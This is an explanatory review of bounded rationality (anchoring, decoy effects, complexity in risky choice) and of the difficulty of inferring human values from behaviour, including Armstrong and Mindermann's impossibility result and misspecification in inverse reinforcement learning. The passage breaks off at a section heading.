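Both costs had the predicted effect in both experiments. Earlier studies had usually found that paying people for accuracy did not reduce the influence of a number they had been given, so the result in the right-hand column was new evidence for the model. That result is based on 43 people, after the researchers excluded 17 of the original 60, mostly for misunderstanding the task.

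The percentages are harder to interpret than the direction of the effects. The computer drew each correct departure time at random from the possible delays, so even a perfect forecaster could not have followed it completely, and part of the shortfall from 100% is ordinary uncertainty. In the second experiment, the starting points that best fitted the predictions were only about 3 minutes apart, although the two times that participants considered were as far apart as the buses (20 minutes in the example timetable). People may have relied mainly on the typical delay and given the suggested time only a little weight.

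Almost any theory would predict that people become less accurate when they lose points for each second they take. The resource-rational model also predicts how much they should adjust at each penalty level. Lieder and colleagues note that they tested only two levels of each penalty, so they could not tell whether people adjust gradually or switch between a fast and a slow way of thinking.

Other tests have been less favourable. *50 Years of Anchoring*, an earlier version of the large meta-analysis, included a preregistered study of 1,968 people in which mental load affected anchoring but incentives did not. *Anchoring and Sleep Inertia* reports that people who had just woken in the night were no more prone to anchoring, although grogginess should make adjustment harder. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* found no evidence that people move steadily in one direction from the anchor,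 and concludes that researchers should discard the model in its current form. Lieder's version allows steps in either direction, so this finding does not refute it. But anchoring disappeared in two studies where people answered on a visual scale or by choosing between two options, which suggests that it depends partly on how people give their answers.

### How a decoy can provide information

Another shortcut is to rely on simple comparisons when it is hard to weigh one feature against another. In *Why Contextual Preference Reversals Maximize Expected Value*, Howes, Warren and colleagues (2016) argue that this can make the decoy effect a sensible response to noisy thinking. In their model, a person calculates what each option is worth and judges which option is higher on each feature, with errors in both steps. The person then chooses the option with the highest expected value given both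 kinds of evidence.

The apartments from the earlier example show why the decoy matters. Apartment A scored 8 for size and 5 for location, B scored 5 and 8, and the decoy C scored 7 and 4. Suppose a renter can see only how the apartments rank on each feature, and knows that scores in the area are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. With only A and B to compare, the higher score on each feature averages 6.7 and the lower 3.3. Each apartment ranks first on one feature and second on the other, so both have an expected total of 10.

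With three apartments, the highest score averages 7.5, the middle one 5, and the lowest 2.5. A is now highest for size and in the middle for location, so its expected total is 12.5. B is lowest for size and highest for location, so its expected total is 10. Adding C has therefore given the renter a reason to choose A over B.

A renter who could add the actual scores without error would get 13 for both apartments and wouldn't need the rankings, which help only when the calculation is unreliable. Howes and colleagues show that a chooser who combines the noisy calculation with the rankings does better than one who uses the calculation alone, and that this chooser also reverses preferences when a decoy appears.

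The example assumes that C was on the market by chance. If an experimenter or an estate agent put C on the list to make A look good, C's position is no evidence of how good A is. A renter who still comes to favour A because of C is using a rule that may work well in other markets but here helps the agent.

Howes and colleagues compared their model with an experiment on gambles. In one pair of problems, people could choose an 83% chance of $12, a 67% chance of $15, or a decoy. The decoy was a 78% chance of $10 in one problem, which is worse than the first gamble in both respects, and a 62% chance of $13 in the other, which is worse than the second. In about 20% of such pairs, people switched gambles when the decoy changed, each time choosing the one that beat it. Switching barely changed their expected winnings, because both gambles were worth about $10 on average.

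If reversals come from noisy evaluation, they should become rarer when one option is clearly better. Farmer, Warren and colleagues (2017) tested this in *The effect of expected value on attraction effect preference reversals*, which Howes and colleagues cite as evidence that the attraction effect weakens as the difference in expected value grows. That fits the Howes model, but also most theories in which people notice large differences more easily than small ones.

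The model's predictions about a related effect, that of phantom decoys, match one earlier set of results but conflict with another. A phantom decoy is an option that looks better than one of the others but turns out to be unavailable.

The decoy effect is robust in surveys but was much weaker among the British wine buyers. Some of the variation may come from differences in taste. For example, a renter who prefers small apartments will not see a smaller apartment as worse on size. Hao and Lewis (2024) found that differences in how people rank the features partly explain why some reverse their choices more than others.

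Time pressure tends to weaken the decoy effect, whereas the adjustment model predicts that it strengthens anchoring. Comparing three options on two features takes time, so someone in a hurry may not get far enough for the decoy to matter. An observer therefore cannot assume that giving people longer to think will bring their choices closer to a context-free ranking.

### Apparent tastes for risk and delay

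Limited thought may also explain some patterns that economists usually attribute to tastes, including the tendency to overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones. In *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity* (2024), the economist Ryan Oprea tested whether this tendency depends on risk.

Participants priced sets of 100 boxes, some of which contained money. In the risky version they would receive the contents of one box chosen at random, and in the riskless version they would receive the average of all the boxes. If 10 boxes held $25 each and the rest were empty, the riskless version was worth exactly $2.50. People still tended to overprice it when few boxes held money and underprice it when most did, as they did with real gambles. Those who made larger errors in the riskless version also showed this pattern more strongly with real gambles. Risk preferences cannot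 explain the riskless prices, so Oprea concludes that much of the pattern comes from the difficulty of the problem.

In *Cognitive Uncertainty* (2023), Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber asked people how sure they were that their decisions were the best ones for them. Those who were less sure responded less to changes in probability, so their answers stayed closer to the middle. Enke and Graeber proposed that people average the stated probability with a default. For instance, someone who gives 60% weight to the stated probability and 40% to a default of 50% will treat a 10% chance as 26% and a 90% chance as 74%. This is the same kind of average as in Lieder's formula, with the middle of the scale as the anchor.

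Similar results exist for impatience. In *Complexity and Time* (2025), Enke, Graeber and Oprea gave people problems in which a payment shrank repeatedly, as if through discounting, but arrived immediately. People still made errors that looked like present bias. An economist who estimated β, the measure of present bias, from such choices could mistake trouble with arithmetic for a preference for having things now.

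Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn and colleagues disputed Oprea's interpretation in a 2025 comment. They pointed out that most of Oprea's participants had made mistakes on questions testing whether they understood the task. The participants who made no mistakes priced the riskless boxes close to their true value, but still showed the familiar pattern with real gambles. On this reading, many participants had confused the riskless boxes with the gambles, and the pattern with gambles does reflect how people feel about risk.

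Excluding everyone who made a mistake may exclude the people who find such problems hardest, and Oprea's explanation is mainly about them. The comment therefore weakens the claim that complexity explains nearly all of the pattern, but complexity may still explain some of it. A better test would be to make the calculation harder for people who clearly understand what they will be paid, and check whether their prices move towards the middle.

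### Can any behaviour be made to look optimal?

A critic could say that resource rationality explains everything too easily, because one can always assume that thinking takes more effort for someone who answers at once than for someone who deliberates for an hour.

In the worked example of anchoring, a researcher who sees only one estimate can always find a step cost that makes it optimal. If someone starts at 90, stopping at 70 after one step is best when a step costs between 10 and 20, and stopping at 60 after two steps is best when a step costs between 5 and 10.

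The researcher must then use the same cost to explain what the person does next. If a step costs the first person between 5 and 10, doubling the penalty for errors should make them take exactly one more step and stop at 55. If they still stop at 60, the researcher has to give up either the claim that they were behaving optimally or some other assumption in the model.

Lieder and Griffiths's method is open to the objection because researchers who use it are meant to revise their assumptions about people's limits when the predictions fail. They answer that the assumed limits should rest on evidence about the mind. Once those limits are realistic, a researcher can stop revising, even if people still fall well short of the optimum. They say it is too early to know how resource-rational people are, and they present the approach as a way of building models more than as a finished theory.

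Researchers can avoid part of the problem by setting the limits themselves, as in the bus experiment. *Time pressure changes how people explore and respond to uncertainty* reports one such experiment, in which 99 people learned about rewards by choosing repeatedly. Under time pressure, their choices depended less on expected rewards, and they repeated earlier choices more often. Because the researchers set the time limit and did not have to infer it from these changes, the changes are better evidence that people economise on thought, though they do not show that people economise by the best possible amount.

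People sometimes think for too long or too little, even in tasks where researchers can calculate the best amount. In one common task, people judge whether more dots are moving left or right and try to earn as many points as they can in the time available. Lieder and Griffiths cite a comparison with the optimal strategy, which found that people gather too much evidence before answering. They would earn more by deciding faster and accepting more errors. Their behaviour could still count as optimal if we assume that they also dislike being wrong. That dislike may be real, and would then be part of what they value, but their slow answers alone don't establish it.

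## Can choices alone separate values from mistakes?

The steak example has the same problem as the slow answers in the dot task, but is simple enough to work out exactly. Samuelson and Swinkels specify what their agent feels and believes, but do not ask what an outsider could infer from its choices. The comparison below extends their example to that question.

### The steak seen from outside

Suppose an observer can see a person's evidence about the dangers of eating a steak and of refusing it. The observer finds that the person eats the steak on the table unless the evidence favours refusing by more than 3/8, or 37.5 percentage points. In Samuelson and Swinkels's terms, y − z = 3/8, where y is the utility of eating and z is the utility of refusing a steak that is present. The observer can learn only this difference from choices at the table. The person would make the same choices whether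 they liked steak, felt pain at refusing it, or were too optimistic about the benefits of eating.

Here are five people who all make the same choices at the table. The fourth is the agent from Samuelson and Swinkels's example.

| Person | y | z | Extra optimism about eating at the table | Push towards a hunt | Would pay to avoid a steak they would refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes steak | 3/8 | 0 | 0 | 3/8 | No |
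| Hates refusing | 0 | −3/8 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Has a false belief | 0 | 0 | 3/8 | 0 | No |
| Likes steak and hates refusing | 1/8 | −1/4 | 0 | 1/8 | Yes |
| Likes steak and has a false belief | 1/8 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/8 | No |

Watching the person decide whether to hunt narrows the possibilities. If they hunt unless the evidence against hunting exceeds 1/8, only the last two rows remain. An observer who assumed that the person reads evidence the same way in both situations could conclude that y is 1/8 and z is −1/4. Without that assumption, the observer couldn't rule out the last row, in which the smell of the steak makes the benefits of eating seem greater than they are.

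Offering to take the steak away distinguishes these two people. When the evidence against eating is strong enough that both refuse, the person who hates refusing would pay up to 1/4 to have the steak removed. The person with the false belief would pay nothing, because refusing costs them nothing. Paying to avoid a steak one would refuse anyway is therefore evidence that refusing is painful, rather than evidence of a false belief about eating.

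It is still not proof, because the person might believe that turning down a visible steak lowers their chance of survival by 25 percentage points. Survival has a utility of 1 in the model, so this belief would have the same effect as a pain of 1/4 on every choice described so far, including the payment. The observer could ask the person to bet on their own survival, but would then have to assume that the person bets sensibly.

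### Any reward function fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that an observer can always find an alternative explanation of this kind. They model a person as a reward function R and a planner P. The reward function gives each act in each situation a number between −1 and 1. The planner, which contains all of the person's reasoning and biases, turns the reward function into a policy π (not the number). The observer knows the policy perfectly, including what the person would do in situations that never arise, and looks for a compatible pair (P, R), meaning one for which P(R) = π.

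Their theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function R, some planner makes the two compatible. To prove it, let P be the planner that produces π whatever reward function it receives. Then P(R) = π for every R.

For instance, a reward function that gives −1 to eating steak and 1 to everything else fits someone who eats steak every day, as long as their planner makes them do so regardless of what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann compare the result to David Hume's argument that facts about how things are cannot by themselves establish how they ought to be.

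This matters to anyone who has to act on the person's behalf, such as the host who must decide whether to refill the bowl of cashews or hide it. Suppose the guest's reward is 1 for one of these and −1 for the other, and the host doesn't know which is which. The wrong choice leaves the guest 2 worse off than the right one. If the host tosses a coin, the expected loss is 1 whichever the guest prefers, and no other method guarantees a smaller expected loss. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general version of this result. If every reward function remains possible, then whatever a machine does, its loss under some reward function is at least half the largest possible loss.

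### Does it help to prefer simpler explanations?

The theorem alone should not worry us much, since any finite set of observations fits countless silly theories. Scientists usually use Occam's razor to reject those theories as needlessly complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann make the more surprising claim that Occam's razor doesn't help here.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) model a person as a pair made up of a reward function, which represents what the person values, and a planner, which maps that reward function to a policy. They measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. They then describe three pairs that fit any policy but from which we learn nothing useful about the person.

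| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about the steak eater |
|---|---|---|
| Produces π whatever the reward function | 0 for everything | Wants nothing, and eats steak anyway |
| Picks the act with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever π does, 0 for anything else | Is perfectly rational, and wants to do exactly what they do |
| Picks the act with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever π does, 0 for anything else | Wants to avoid everything they do, and fails every time |

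These pairs are nearly as simple as the simplest compatible pair. Adding a short instruction, "apply the planner to the reward function", to the shortest program for a compatible pair turns it into a program for the policy. Another short instruction turns the policy into one of the three pairs in the table, for example by adding a reward function that is always zero. The added instructions are the same length however complicated the person is. If they take 500 bits and the shortest program is a million bits long, none of the three pairs needs more than 1,000,500 bits.

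A similar argument applies to the pair we would consider correct. Define −P as the planner that treats every reward function as if its sign were reversed, so that −P(R) = P(−R). Then −P(−R) = P(R) = π. So if (P, R) is compatible with the policy, (−P, −R) is too, and it takes only a few more symbols to write down. If the correct explanation is that someone wants to be healthy and sometimes gives in to steak, the reversed explanation is that they want to be ill but usually act against that aim. Simplicity gives little reason to choose between them, because a program that minimises a reward function is about as short as one that maximises it. But a machine that maximised the reversed reward function would try to make the person ill.

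Armstrong and Mindermann assume a "reasonable" programming language in proving these results, one in which the extra instructions are short. Someone could invent a language in which the correct pair was a single symbol and everything else was very long. There is no generally accepted definition of a reasonable language, though ordinary ones seem to qualify.

They also consider measures of simplicity that count a program's running time. The pair with no wants still counts as simple, since it takes hardly any longer to run than the policy. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs in the table. But one could then build a pair that uses the one with no wants in half of all situations and the perfectly rational one in the other half, and this combined pair would be just as uninformative.

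### The part they do not prove

These proofs don't show that a learner who prefers simplicity would choose a useless pair. The standard way of turning simplicity into probability halves an explanation's weight for each extra bit of length, so one that is 10 bits longer gets about a thousandth of the weight. If the correct pair were the simplest, a learner might strongly favour it over the three in the table. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument therefore also depends on the correct pair being more complex than those three, which they call a conjecture.

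One of their three arguments for this is that a correct pair contains a great deal of detail about bias. You could use it to work out how far a person falls short of their own goals in every situation, including how much a social security number affects what they will pay for chocolate as opposed to wine. The useless pairs contain no such detail, because they imply that the person never falls short or always does.

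Another argument is that judgements about rationality depend on who is judging. Psychologists have found that Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour differently. People also disagree about which choices are rational in the Allais paradox, a set of gambles where many people violate a standard axiom of decision theory, and some change their minds after hearing an argument. An explanation of someone's behaviour that agreed with another person's judgements would therefore contain information about both people. Finally, Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people have studied human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple way to infer values from behaviour.

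All three arguments are weaker than they look. The correct pair is surely complex, but so is human behaviour, and the pair's complexity matters only if it exceeds that of the shortest program for the behaviour. If that program works by applying the person's reasoning to their wants, it already contains the correct pair. The useless pairs would then be slightly longer, because they would need the same code to generate the policy, plus more code to obscure how it was generated. Disagreement between judges shows that people use different standards, but one of those standards could still match the simplest program. A long search without success is only weak evidence, since physicists have not found a final theory either.

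The same trick works in physics. One can describe the history of the universe as simple laws acting on some starting conditions, or as a single law that lists everything that ever happens. That law needn't be much more complex, because it can use the simple laws to generate the list. Few people conclude from this that simplicity is no guide to the laws of nature.

But the comparison also shows why the problem is worse for values. Any compatible description of the universe will do for predicting what will happen, but a machine that acts for someone needs the reward function itself. Pairs of planner and reward function that fit the same behaviour can lead the machine to do opposite things. There may also be no sharp division between planner and reward function. The shortest program for a person's behaviour might have dozens of interacting parts, and someone would still have to decide which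 of them the machine should serve and which it should try to improve on.

### A spin of the wheel and a bar with nuts

Anchoring seems like an obvious mistake, which makes it a good test of how we tell mistakes from values. In Armstrong's example, someone watches a film clip and then says how much they would pay for a bar of chocolate. In one version of the clip, a character wondering what to pay for the bar spins a wheel, which lands on either £0.01 or £100. The viewer offers £1 after the low number and £3 after the high one. In another version, a character bites into the bar, showing whether it has nuts. The viewer offers £1 for the bar without nuts and £3 for the bar with them.

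Both clips change the price by £2, but most people would say that the viewer likes nuts and was misled by the wheel. Nuts are part of the chocolate and the number isn't, but this alone doesn't make the number's effect a mistake. People will also pay more for hot soup on a cold day, and the weather isn't part of the soup. A reward function could make chocolate more valuable after a high number, just as it can make soup more valuable after a cold walk.

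Armstrong suggests looking at how the viewer reaches the price. Suppose one part of the viewer's mind picks out what is relevant to a question and passes it to a second part, which sets the price. When the bar has nuts, the first part passes that on. It does not pass on the number from the wheel, but the number still affects the price because the second part also has access to the clip. If we assume that a person's values depend on what they treat as relevant, the effect of the nuts on the price counts as a preference and that of the wheel as a bias.

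Another creature could offer exactly the same prices as the viewer while internally passing on information about the number but not the nuts. By the same assumption, this creature really does value chocolate more after a high number, and its response to nuts is a bias. To tell the two apart, an observer needs both to see inside them and to make the assumption about relevance. That assumption is normative because no observation could establish it.

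### Would brains, speech or new situations settle it?

In practice, nobody knows a person's whole policy, so we have reason to reject useless pairs that don't predict new choices. For example, a reward function that gives 1 to each choice someone has made so far implies nothing about what they will order in a new restaurant, whereas an explanation based on hunger, taste and price makes a prediction we can check.

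This reply depends on the explanations making different predictions. They often do when data are limited, but we can always construct another explanation that matches a successful one. Once we have used the explanation based on hunger, taste and price to predict what the person will do in every situation, we can pair the resulting policy with a reward function of zero. The new pair will predict the next meal just as well. Observing new situations can help us find the right policy by eliminating pairs that get it wrong, but it can't distinguish between pairs that produce the same policy.

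*What is ambitious value learning?* considers the most generous case, in which a machine has unlimited computing power and can place people in any simulated situation, with false memories of how they got there. Even then, the machine would need a good model of human mistakes to do better than people do for themselves. One proposal in the discussion below the essay is to let people say how they want their lives to go, and to learn their values from the lives they would choose. This assumes that what people say on that subject is more reliable than the rest of what they do. The assumption may be sensible, but people's behaviour doesn't establish it. For example, "I wish I hadn't eaten that" could be a sincere report of what the speaker values, or a polite thing to say to a doctor.

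Brains should provide better evidence than choices alone, because the same behaviour can have different reasons. In another of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a very strong hand. Only one hand could beat hers, but Bob is betting as though he has it. Alice calls. She may want to win money, or she may be attracted to Bob and want to flatter him by letting him win. Examining her thought process would show which. If she wants to win, she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above half, whereas if she wants to lose, she estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below half.

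But this only works if we know that something in Alice's brain represents her chance of winning, and neurons don't have labels like the ones a programmer can give variables. Steven Byrnes asked Armstrong whether a perfect model of the human brain would help, and guessed that it would only with a rule for inferring beliefs, preferences and biases from it.

Sometimes even full knowledge of how an agent works is not enough to tell its values from its mistakes. *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, an earlier essay by Armstrong, describes a machine whose entire program is to keep pressing one button until an outsider presses a switch, and then to keep pressing another. We could say that the machine wants to press the first button and the switch forces it to stop, as brain surgery might. We could also say that it always wanted to press the second button and the switch lets it do so,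 or that the switch changes what it enjoys. The machine is so simple that there may be no fact about which of these is right. Human brains are much richer, so the example doesn't show that the same is true of people.

A more ambitious reply is to look for the simplest explanation of everything that produced the behaviour, including the person's brain, upbringing and evolutionary history. The three useless pairs would then look much worse, because none of them explains why people have taste buds or feel hungry. This assumes the simplest causal explanation contains parts we can recognise as wants and beliefs.

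Samuelson and Swinkels's model is an explanation of this kind, and it contains such parts. If it were true, and we knew how the agent interpreted its signals, we could say that y is 1/8 and z is −1/4. We would still have to decide whether the person valued avoiding the pain of refusing a steak, or whether that pain was a nuisance they would be better off without. One could answer that we value whatever helped our ancestors reproduce, and that everything else is a means or a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann reject a similar suggestion, that researchers could reinterpret many biases as the best use of limited thought in ancestral environments, partly because it assumes that human goals are roughly the same as evolution's. People's use of contraception is good evidence against that assumption.

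### How economists recover preferences and beliefs

Economists have long known that choices alone can't reveal everything about a person's values and beliefs. Suppose someone faces two situations, with two possible acts in each. An observer of their choices learns two numbers, which are how often they choose the first act in each situation. The observer wants to know nine: four rewards, four beliefs about how likely each act is to lead to one situation or the other, and how much the person discounts the future. Rawat and Rust show that the unknowns outnumber the observations in general, so economists have to add assumptions that don't come from the choices.

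Choices don't fully determine a person's values, even if the person makes no systematic mistakes. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states that an observer who already knows what each act leads to and how much the person discounts the future can still move reward between one situation and the next without changing any choice.

For example, a woman walks to a shop and buys chocolate. Rewards at the next step count half as much to her as rewards now. These two sets of rewards lead to exactly the same behaviour:

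| | Staying at home | Walking to the shop | Buying the chocolate | Leaving without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She likes chocolate | 0 | −1 | 10 | 0 |
| She likes the walk and hates leaving empty-handed | 0 | 4 | 0 | −10 |

Setting out is worth 4 in both rows (−1 plus half of 10 in the first, 4 plus half of 0 in the second). Once the woman is in the shop, buying beats leaving by 10 in both rows. This is much like the choice between a liking for steak and a pain at refusing it, except that here her beliefs are not in doubt.

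The two rows predict different choices if the road is blocked and the same walk only brings her back home. She never enters the shop, so she can neither buy chocolate nor leave without it. Setting out is then worth −1 in the first row and 4 in the second, so the woman who likes chocolate stays at home, while the one who likes the walk still goes. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that observing someone in two sufficiently different environments can reveal their rewards up to a constant, which doesn't affect choices. The proof assumes that the rewards stay the same and that the person responds to each environment as well as the model predicts. If the woman sets out along the blocked road out of habit, an observer relying on the proof would conclude that she likes walking.

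Another common restriction is to fix the reward of one act in every situation. Rawat and Rust describe a study of people who read serial fiction online, in which the economists assumed that giving up on a story was worth zero so that they could measure every other reward against it. Rawat and Rust warn that a wrong assumption like this can give the wrong rewards even when the model fits the observed choices perfectly. They point out that a perfect fit proves little, because one can get it by setting the reward of each act to the logarithm of how often the person chooses it. The person then appears to behave optimally whatever they do, like Armstrong and Mindermann's perfectly rational steak eater.

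Beliefs need restrictions too. Economists often assume rational expectations, which means that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. Economists can then estimate those probabilities from data and attribute all remaining patterns to preferences. But this assumption rules out false beliefs, so it can't help us decide whether the steak eater has one.

Researchers can also assume people's preferences and infer their beliefs from their choices. Anderson, Rosen, Rust and Wong (2025) did this with professional tennis players, who choose where to aim each serve. They assumed that servers care only about winning the game. With some further restrictions on the form the beliefs could take, they estimated what servers believed about how each direction affected their chances. They concluded that servers often chose badly because their beliefs were distorted. If they had assumed accurate beliefs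 instead, they would have had to explain the same serves by a preference for aiming in certain directions. It is very plausible that professional tennis players care only about winning, but few human activities have such an obvious goal.

People's mistakes may also follow a known pattern. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* considers someone who chooses badly at first and improves with practice. The paper proves that an observer can learn the person's reward function with a guaranteed level of accuracy for some kinds of improvement, and that no such guarantee is possible for others. This approach suits people who improve with practice, such as chess beginners, better than the people who were still anchored after listening to an unpleasant tone nine times.

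These methods can work well for prediction. Rawat and Rust cite field experiments in which a model estimated from a control group accurately predicted how people in the treatment group would change their behaviour. Some predictions are the same for every reward function that fits the data, so economists can make them without knowing which function is correct. But Rawat and Rust say there has been relatively little work on people with bounded rationality, or on whether their poor choices come from false beliefs or from an inability to work out what is best.

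The steak example shows what can go wrong when a restriction is false. An economist who assumed that refusing always has zero value would infer a liking for steak of 3/8 at the table and 1/8 before a hunt. Those figures would fit every choice in both situations. But they would also imply that the person would pay nothing to have an unwanted steak taken away, when in fact they would pay up to 1/4.

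## What happens when a learner assumes the wrong kind of mistake?

A learner cannot separate values from mistakes using choices alone, so it has to assume something about how people go wrong. Most methods of inverse reinforcement learning assume Boltzmann rationality, where errors are random. If the real errors follow a pattern, the learner mistakes the pattern for a preference. A learner's model is called misspecified when it differs from how people actually choose.

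### A short-sighted walker

*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) describes a simulated person on a small grid who plans only a few steps ahead. The person heads for a small reward nearby because a larger one is more than those few steps away. A learner that assumes the person's mistakes are random concludes that the larger reward can't be worth much more than the small one.

The learner can even get the order of someone's preferences wrong. Suppose someone walks along a road with two cafés. The first is worth 3 to them and the second, further on, is worth 5. They think only a few minutes ahead, so walking past the first café seems to be worth 0. If they otherwise follow the Boltzmann rule with β at 1, they stop at the first café about 95% of the time. A learner that assumes they compared both cafés will conclude that the first is worth 3 more than the second, when it is really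 worth 2 less.

Watching more walks doesn't correct the error. After 100 walks, the learner's 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about 2.1 to 3.9, and after 10,000 it would run from 2.9 to 3.1. The true figure of −2 is outside both. With more walks, the learner estimates more precisely how often the person stops, but it still infers a value from that frequency in the wrong way.

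It would help more to observe the person starting from a point where both cafés are close enough to consider. From there, they choose the second 88% of the time. No single difference in value between the cafés fits the choices from both starting points, so a learner could discover that its model was wrong by checking the fit, but if it only pooled equal numbers of walks from each point, it would conclude that the cafés were worth almost the same.

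### Mistakes can be informative

A learner that knows how someone goes wrong can sometimes learn more from them than from a perfectly rational person. Chan and colleagues simulated people with eight kinds of irrationality, including optimism, steep discounting of the future and planning only a few steps ahead. Seven of the eight, when set to the right strength, made the person's rewards easier to infer than a rational person's, as long as the learner had enough data and knew both the kind of irrationality and its strength.

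This happens because irrational behaviour can vary more with what the person wants than rational behaviour does. In one grid, a rational person always takes the long way round a hole to reach the larger reward, whatever the smaller one is worth. A short-sighted person goes for the smaller reward if it is worth anything, so a learner can tell whether it has any value to them. Random errors can help in a similar way. If someone always picks tea over coffee, a learner can tell only that they prefer tea, but if they pick tea 88% of the time, the learner can also use the Boltzmann rule to work out how much they prefer it.

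Chan and colleagues found the same effect in a driving simulation with four possible sets of rewards. A driver who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same under all four, and the learner gave the correct set a probability of about 25% (geometric mean), no better than a guess. A driver who planned only three steps ahead would go off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and the learner gave the correct set a probability of about 50%.

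When the learner wrongly assumed Boltzmann rationality, it often did worse than if it had ignored the behaviour altogether. In the café example, suppose the learner starts out thinking it equally likely that either café is worth 2 more than the other. Each time the person stops at the first café, the odds in its favour go up by a factor of 7.4. After three stops they are about 400 to 1, so the learner has almost ruled out the truth, which it initially gave a 50% chance.

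In Chan and colleagues' simulations, using the wrong model of a person's irrationality harmed reward inference far more than the irrationality itself did. A learner that assumed the right kind of irrationality but the wrong strength still usually did much better than one that assumed random error. However, each simulated person had a single bias that the researchers chose, whereas real people have many at once. The researchers used simulations because nobody can check an inferred reward against a real person's true one.

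### Do small errors in the model matter?

The Boltzmann rule is badly wrong about the café walker, so it isn't surprising that the learner infers badly wrong values. More worryingly, *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that even a nearly correct model can lead to very wrong values. It also proves that this won't happen under certain assumptions.

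Their negative result applies when people choose from a continuous range, such as how hard to press a pedal. For any set of observed choices, a person could behave almost exactly as the learner's model predicts and still have a true reward very far from the one the learner infers. The squared error in the inferred reward would be more than half the maximum that the range of possible rewards allows, so if that range is unlimited, the error can be arbitrarily large.

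To construct a person who misleads the learner, Hong and colleagues add a bias at exactly the choices in the data. In a simplified version of their example, someone picks a number between 0 and 1, and the learner tries to infer whether they prefer high or low numbers. The learner sees them pick 0.9 and infers that they prefer high numbers. In fact, this person prefers low numbers but is strongly attracted to a tiny range around 0.9. The range is so narrow that the attraction hardly affects their overall behaviour, but it contains the only choice the learner saw. The researchers think this is unlikely in practice, because the bias has to match the data so precisely.

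Their positive result limits the average error. If θ* is the number that describes the person's true reward and θ̃ is the learner's estimate, then

E[(θ̃ − θ*)²] ≤ (2/c) × D

where D measures how far the person's choice probabilities differ from those the learner's model predicts for the true reward (the Kullback–Leibler divergence), averaged over the situations the person meets. The constant c is larger when different rewards lead to more clearly different choices. Halving D halves the limit on the squared error, which reduces the limit on the error itself by about 30%.

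The proof assumes that choices respond to rewards in a regular way, called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if raising a reward makes an act less likely, raising it further can't make that act more likely again. The café walker violates this assumption because they behave the same way whatever the second café is worth.

Hong and colleagues also show that D has an upper limit, which shrinks in proportion to the error in the learner's estimate of how much the person discounts the future. But this limit can be very loose. Suppose there are two possible acts and no reward is larger than 1. If the learner thinks that each step into the future counts 99% as much as the one before, and the true figure is 90%, the theorem guarantees only that D is below 360. D is only about 1.8 for the café walker, whose preference the learner gets backwards.

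Their experiments are more encouraging. They recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad, and trained a program to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, so a learner that assumed near-perfect play misjudged where they were trying to land. As the researchers mixed more of the imitated behaviour into the learner's model, its estimate of the target steadily improved. This was a favourable test, because every change moved the model directly towards the correct one. A researcher who corrects one bias but overlooks another can't be sure that the estimate will improve.

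### What the Boltzmann model can and can't get wrong

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Skalse and Abate worked out exactly which errors the Boltzmann model can tolerate. They assumed unlimited data, so more observations would not fix any of the failures they found.

If the learner only has to identify the best action, it will succeed as long as the person takes that action more often than any other, which the café walker does not. If it has to rank every possible policy correctly, it can be wrong about β but nothing else. For example, suppose three dishes are worth 3, 2 and 1 to someone who orders them 50%, 20% and 30% of the time. The learner will correctly recommend the first dish, but if the kitchen runs out of it, the learner will recommend the third, which is the worst.

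*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) summarises this work as showing that an incorrect model of behaviour almost always leads to an incorrect reward function. That summary is fair if a "correct" reward function must rank all the options correctly, but too strong if the learner only needs to identify the best one.

Skalse and Abate also showed that the learner must know exactly how much the person discounts the future and how likely each act is to lead to each outcome. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) proved that an error in either, however small, is not guaranteed to do only a little harm. In 2022 they had supposed that small errors would do little harm.

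The woman who walked to a shop for chocolate shows why. Her rewards were −1 for the walk, 10 for buying the chocolate and 0 for leaving without it. Suppose she values rewards at the next step 0.51 times as much as rewards now, but the learner assumes 0.5. Setting out is really worth −1 + 0.51 × 10 = 4.1 to her. The learner can explain her choices perfectly with rewards of 499.1 for the walk, −990 for buying and −1,000 for leaving, because 499.1 − 0.5 × 990 is also 4.1. But if a machine uses these rewards with the correct figure of 0.51, it will calculate that setting out is worth 499.1 − 0.51 × 990 = −5.8 and keep her at home.

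If the error in the discount rate were smaller, the invented rewards would have to be even larger to do the same harm. A learner designed to favour small rewards would never choose them. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their analysis covers the worst case, and that ruling out some reward functions in advance might avoid the problem, as long as the true one is kept.

Skalse and Abate also criticise Hong and colleagues for measuring error by the numerical distance between rewards. If A is worth 0.01 more than B in one reward function and 0.01 less in another, the two functions are numerically close but lead to opposite choices. Skalse and Abate instead compare how reward functions rank policies.

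The two pairs of results are compatible. Hong and colleagues limit the average error under regularity assumptions, and the learner in their experiments had only one unknown number to infer, such as the position of a landing pad. Skalse and Abate look for a guarantee that holds for every reward function a person could have. How much a small modelling error matters therefore depends largely on how much the learner already knows about what the person might want.

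A later result, from *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), applies to people whose choices are only slightly mistaken. If a reward close to the person's true one would fully explain their behaviour, then with enough data the learned reward works about as well in a new environment as the one that explains the behaviour. This doesn't help with the café walker, because the reward that explains their choices gives the second café a value of 0, far from its true value of 5.

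### Options a person never considered

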